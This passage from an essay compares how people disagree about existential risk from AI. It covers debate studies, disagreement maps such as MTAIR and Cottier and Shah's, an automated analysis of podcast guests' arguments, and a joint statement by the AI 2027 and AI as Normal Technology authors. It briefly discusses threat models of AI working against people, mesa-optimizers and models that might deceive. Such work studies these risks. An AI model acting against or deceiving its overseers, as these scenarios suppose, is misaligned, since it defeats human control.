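The remaining person had heard nothing. The pattern fits the 2023 project, whose participants knew the arguments well and hardly changed their minds. It also supports Field's suggestion that unfamiliarity with the arguments keeps some people unconcerned, and supports it more clearly than Field's own experiment with short texts did.

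The Harvard study is a poor test of whether debate persuades skeptics, because hardly any seem to have come. The median answer before the event was already in the 40 to 60 percent range. The ten people at "expert level" had rated themselves by how much they had heard or read, and only two of them changed their answers. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. A good talk by a skeptic might have moved newcomers just as far in the other direction. The survey also doesn't show which belief changed. Someone who went from 30 to 50 percent may have decided that capable AI is more likely, or that it is harder to control.

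Recent work outside AI risk suggests a better way to organize such debates. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) addresses a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture. The rival researchers disagreed about whether people overestimate even more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. Language models extracted the competing claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined and preregistered. People did overestimate more when the faces belonged to a local minority, and the two sides' confidence in the main hypotheses converged when they saw the results.

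The study had no comparison group without AI, so the convergence may be due entirely to the experiments. An AI risk project can't copy the experiments, but it could copy the sorting of claims, which might have shown the organizers in 2023 that Flint and Blake needed different cruxes. Participants would have to trust the sorting, however, and they may not see a language model as neutral when they are arguing about whether such systems can think or might deceive them.

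## Maps of the disagreement

A disagreement map is a diagram of the claims in a dispute, drawn before anyone argues. Each box contains a claim, and an arrow from one box to another means that the answer to the first claim affects how likely the second is. A person's place on the map depends on which claims they reject. Verbal taxonomies of skeptics list similar claims, but without arrows they don't show which beliefs should change when another one does.

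The table below maps the five positions. For simplicity, it leaves out misuse and weaker AI, so a catastrophe requires all of the first four claims to be true.

| Claim | Arrow from | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Computers could do what it takes to threaten humanity | Nothing | People with the biological-requirement view |
| Capable AI will exist by 2100 | The claim above | People with the slow-progress view |
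| Some capable AI will work against people | The claim above | Some people with the overstated-risk view, such as LeCun |
| People will fail to stop it | The claim above | Others with the overstated-risk view, such as Omar |
| Talk of extinction makes AI's present harms harder to deal with | Nothing | Anyone who isn't a harm critic |
| There are grounds for putting probabilities on these claims | Nothing | People who refuse to quantify |

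Ingrid and Omar reach their 1 percent through doubts at different places on this map. Ingrid's doubt is near the top, and she disputes little of what comes after. Omar gives capable AI an 80 percent chance, but he might then see a 25 percent chance that some of it works against people and a 5 percent chance that people fail to stop it, which multiplies out to 1 percent. Someone who agrees with LeCun could swap the 25 and the 5 and reach the same total. Ingrid also has to specify whether she thinks computers could never be that capable or just won't be by 2100.

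### Two maps by people who worry about AI

Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, drew an early map to help researchers see where they disagree. The map covers 15 hypotheses, such as whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent with goals, whether AI's abilities will jump suddenly, and whether small problems could accumulate into a catastrophe. Its arrows represent evidence rather than strict logic, and Cottier and Shah warn readers not to follow an arrow if they disagree with the reasoning written next to it.

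The map includes an idea only if it was closely connected to AI systems working against people and had been explained well enough for the map's creators to find it plausible. It omits premises that seemed uncontroversial among safety researchers, including the claim that people will use AI in settings where a failure could be catastrophic, which many skeptics would dispute.

None of the 15 hypotheses is about whether AGI is possible or when it will arrive, so Ingrid has nothing to reject. The closest one is whether current machine-learning methods can reach human level. On this map, doubt about that is a reason to do more basic research but doesn't affect whether to worry. A commenter pointed out that the map also omits misuse, AI's effect on other dangers such as nuclear war, and whether AI researchers will be careful without being told to. The choice of arrows also depended partly on space.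 When another reader asked about an arrow, one of the map's makers wasn't certain why it was there, and said that a different arrow was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget".

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) presented a much larger version in 2021. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes added sections on arguments by analogy and on different routes to high-level machine intelligence. These additions would give Ingrid a place on the map. The team also wanted to attach probabilities to the boxes. Software would then repeatedly pick random values, follow the arrows and count how often a catastrophe resulted.

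When experts agree on a map's structure, the usual way to get the probabilities is to average their answers for each box. On the mixed panel, that would repeat the error of multiplying the mean *a* by the mean *c*. Running each expert's answers through the map separately avoids this, but only if all the experts accept the same boxes and arrows. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post by the team, concludes that averaging is not enough for AI, because experts disagree about the structure as well as the numbers.

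The team therefore started with vocabulary, asking people to sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and discussing their choices. At the time of the post, it had tried this only internally and had found no good way to summarize the results. The team also thought the conceptual map might be more valuable than any numbers.

One box in the map is about whether "mesa-optimizers" will emerge, meaning AI systems that develop goals of their own during training. According to the post, people who aren't already concerned about this probably can't give a useful answer because they don't know the term, so the answers would come mainly from people who worry. Any map of this kind has the same problem. Most of Field's respondents had barely heard of instrumental convergence, a term no more obscure than "mesa-optimizer".

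Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023), in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, put numbers on a narrower map, built from Carlsmith's premises. People who discussed the model with them wanted to give equal weight to evidence from outside it. For example, they argued that market interest rates make a high risk less likely, presumably because investors who expected the end of the world would behave differently. If the premises imply a risk of 5 percent, the outside evidence suggests 0.1 percent, and a skeptic averages the two, her answer is about 2.6 percent, even though she may accept every premise. She disagrees with the whole style of argument, and the map would not show this unless somebody added a box for it.

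### Letting software draw the map

Meyer's (2025) master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes a successor to MTAIR that draws a map in minutes instead of the weeks it takes by hand. A language model extracts the claims in a written argument and the links between them. It then adds probabilities to make a Bayesian network, in which each claim has a probability for every combination of answers to the claims it depends on. Meyer tested it on Carlsmith's report and calls the extraction imperfect and the validation preliminary.

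Carlsmith's argument is unusually easy to map because he numbered his premises and gave a probability for each. Jaeger gives reasons but no such list of probabilities. Software that mapped his essay automatically would have to supply any numbers itself, and readers could easily mistake them for his.

Quantified maps of disagreement are still uncommon. The 2026 workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* found that most work on catastrophic AI risk is qualitative and usually handles disagreement through discussion or multiple scenarios rather than explicit probabilities.

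### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) presents a much bigger, automatically generated map that doesn't use probabilities. It covers what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks. The current version, from September 2026, includes episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately summarized each guest's views and broke them into conclusions and premises, and a third model compared their work and made the final decision. The models also filled in premises that a guest had apparently taken for granted.

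The corpus contains 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 are optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The software compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different guest, more than 9,000 pairs. It classified the two conclusions as inconsistent with each other in 82 percent of the pairs. It then searched for conflicting premises and marked a conflict as a "root" if settling the others wouldn't resolve it.

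The first version of *Why They Disagree*, from December 2025, divided premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The current version separates forecasts from facts and calls the moral ones "evaluative". These are its results for existential risk (the figures for definitional premises are what remains after subtracting the others):

| Kind of premise | Example from a guest | Share of root conflicts | Share of premises |
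|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | People can use good AIs against rogue ones | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | Countermeasures have followed every breakthrough | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science | About 4% | About 5.5% |

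Guests disagreed mostly about how AI works and what will happen, and seldom about what would be good. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both consider extinction unacceptable. The software found seven conflicts between them, four of which depend on whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine. Landgrebe and Smith use the same comparison for building an AGI at all.

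Koçak and colleagues summarize the dispute as "design versus emergence". Optimists tend to see AI as a designed object whose makers can anticipate and control its behavior, while pessimists see a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what people can foresee.

That contrast fits Omar and LeCun better than Ingrid. The software grouped the arguments on each side by the causal story they relied on. Ten guests told one of the most common optimistic stories, "no credible near-term path to superintelligence". It supported ten arguments, while the claim that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it supported six. Someone who expects superintelligence in 200 years may well agree with the pessimists about what it would do. The study's catalog of stories separates these two kinds of optimist, but the comparison of pairs puts them on the same side, as a survey median does. Koçak and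 colleagues, rather than the software, drew the contrast by matching the two sides' stories by hand, based on their own understanding.

The finding about values seems fairly solid. If anything, the 11 percent overstates the moral disagreement, because the evaluative category includes standards of evidence, as the example in the table shows. The same software classified about a third of conflicts in the debate over AI companions as evaluative, so it can evidently detect such conflicts when guests express them. But the models inferred 42.5 percent of the evaluative premises in the corpus, and if they attributed the usual values to everybody, people would look more united than they are.

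### Is the podcast study reliable?

Two doctoral students checked the extraction by identifying the arguments in 30 randomly chosen summaries themselves and then judging the software's version. In November 2025, at least one of them was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. In June 2026, they accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented.

This is a good result for the step tested, but it doesn't cover the steps before and after. The students read summaries written by language models, not the conversations, so they couldn't notice anything the summaries had lost. For the later steps (deciding which premises conflict, what kind of conflict it is and which conflicts are roots), Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with each other, but models trained on similar text can easily make the same mistake. The percentages in the table depend entirely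 on these later steps. A convincing check would have people classify a few hundred conflicts without seeing the software's answers.

Podcast guests also aren't a sample of AI experts. A host picks them because they are interesting to listen to for two or three hours, and Koçak and colleagues call them "expert and expert-adjacent". They include LeCun and Yampolskiy, but also the investor Marc Andreessen and the economist Paul Krugman. The percentages count pairs of arguments rather than people, so a guest who reached many conclusions affects them more than a guest who reached one. The two arguments in a pair can also be years apart. In the debate about jobs, one published comparison pairs guests from episodes 54 and 367, who may have been forecasting from different evidence.

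The study is therefore a good source of arguments but a poor guide to how many experts accept each one. A survey team could use its catalog of 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic stories about existential risk to write the answer options for a question about experts' reasons for their views.

### A map that the opponents drew themselves

Most maps depend on someone else's reading of people's beliefs. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in the magazine Asterisk in November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) mapped their own views. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan signed on behalf of *AI as Normal Technology*, and Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen signed on behalf of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft, and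 the others edited it until they agreed that it represented their views.

The statement lists 11 points of agreement. All of them thought AI would matter at least as much as the internet. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that governments should watch for rapid improvement that a company keeps secret. They also agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as the best people. Beyond that point their views separate:

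| Question | Kapoor and Narayanan | *AI 2027* team |
|---|---|---|
| Will strong AGI exist within ten years? | They don't expect it any time soon | More likely than not |
| What limits progress? | AI needs feedback from use in the real world, which takes time | Mainly AI's own abilities, until it automates AI research |
| Do high test scores mean that AI can do the job? | No, and people will outperform it in many jobs for at least 50 years | Not fully, but some tests are important evidence |
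| Can other controls make up for poor alignment? | They will help manage AI's effects | Only while AI is fairly weak |

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their framework will have failed if strong AGI arrives within the decade. Its arrival is therefore a good crux for these five people, who disagree about how likely it is but would draw a similar conclusion from it. Kapoor and Narayanan lean more toward the slow-progress view than the skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose views would have changed little if powerful AI had arrived. But Kapoor and Narayanan didn't say how likely a catastrophe would be with strong AGI, and a "not normal" outcome could also be very good.

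Opponents who write together can also correct descriptions of each other's views. The AI Futures Project had earlier attributed to Kapoor and Narayanan the thesis that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". In the joint statement, Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, and that a gradual route to strong AGI might exist but ends further in the future than anyone can reasonably foresee. A reader of the earlier list might have mistakenly placed them close to Jaeger.

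Agreement between opponents doesn't make a forecast correct. All five expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical results of 2026 already make that forecast look too cautious, at least if mathematics counts as science.

The group had begun with a two-day workshop in July 2025, where several of them looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. They planned to develop measurements that would show early on which of the two futures is coming. Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped start CRUX, a project introduced in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). It gives AI agents long real-world tasks, such as developing and publishing a mobile app with almost no help. The project also plans to test the automation of AI research, where the two sides expect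 different things. But Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) lists nobody from the *AI 2027* team among the authors. A result would settle more of the disagreement if both sides had said in advance what they would conclude from it.

### Where harm critics belong

The harm critique is hard to place on any map whose arrows all lead to extinction. The podcast study found an example in its data on jobs. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, had argued that talk of AGI alignment distracts from immediate problems such as job losses, and Krugman had argued that automation today is no different in kind from earlier waves. The software first classified their conclusions as incompatible, but then found no conflicting premises, because Krugman was describing what is happening to jobs while Ng was arguing about what deserves attention.

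People who refuse to quantify the risk are also hard to classify. When guests disagreed about whether a probability estimate was a valid reason for belief, the models sometimes produced a category outside the scheme, and Koçak and colleagues reclassified those conflicts as evaluative. They acknowledge that their scheme doesn't distinguish disagreement about the world from disagreement about what counts as evidence.

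One remedy is to draw arrows from present harms to extinction. Meyer's thesis includes a case study of an argument that near-term AI could increase existential risk from other sources. A critic who thinks disinformation is weakening governments might accept such a map. Salvaggio probably wouldn't, because he objects to the attention that extinction gets. To include his objection, the map would need a second outcome, such as how much harm AI does by 2030, and an arrow to it from what officials spend their time on.

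### Do maps explain or improve forecasts?

If a map explains someone's estimate, the probabilities they give for its claims should multiply to roughly the overall probability they give when asked directly. Carlsmith's published spreadsheet of superforecasters' answers allows this check, and any survey that uses a map could include it. A large gap would mean that the person's estimate comes from something that isn't on the map.

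People may also be wrong about their own cruxes. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict theirs, using 59 college basketball games and 15 questions about world events. They had a model predict which factual questions its forecasts would disagree on. An important fact that every forecast treats the same way would not count as a crux. They then generated many separate forecasts of the same event and compared them in pairs to find the real disagreements. The predicted and real cruxes overlapped less than they would have if the items had been shuffled between the two lists at random. For one game, a predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts differed on things like how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game.

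This experiment is not direct evidence about people, but the participants in the 2023 project also gave very different answers about the same event after ten minutes and after an hour. The experiment also suggests that organizers could map the disagreement better by collecting written reasons from many forecasters and looking for the factual claims on which they differ, instead of asking a few researchers to name the cruxes. LEAP's panelists have already written enough for someone to try this.

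Even well-chosen cruxes may give forecasters little information. *CruxBench* (2026) has language models name smaller questions that bear on an event in a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. It scores each question by how far the market's probability moves when that question is resolved. Reber and colleagues report that the best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking a moment at random. Learning the result of a coin toss is worth 1 bit.

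There seems to be no published test of whether a map makes forecasts of AI risk more accurate. Conditional trees produced questions that forecasters expected to be informative, but that expectation doesn't show that the questions improve accuracy. Jakub Krys, who has run elicitation workshops for detailed risk models, defends the models by saying that experts told his team they preferred narrower questions. He also points out that somebody still has to combine the narrow answers reliably, and experts can be more comfortable with a question without being more accurate.

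To avoid waiting until 2100, an organizer could test whether maps improve forecasts on a question that resolves within a year, such as whether AI will run a research project without help. Half of the panel would receive a map of the claims behind the question, and the other half would receive the same information as ordinary text. If the half with the map scored no better, the map would be useful only for showing why panelists disagree.
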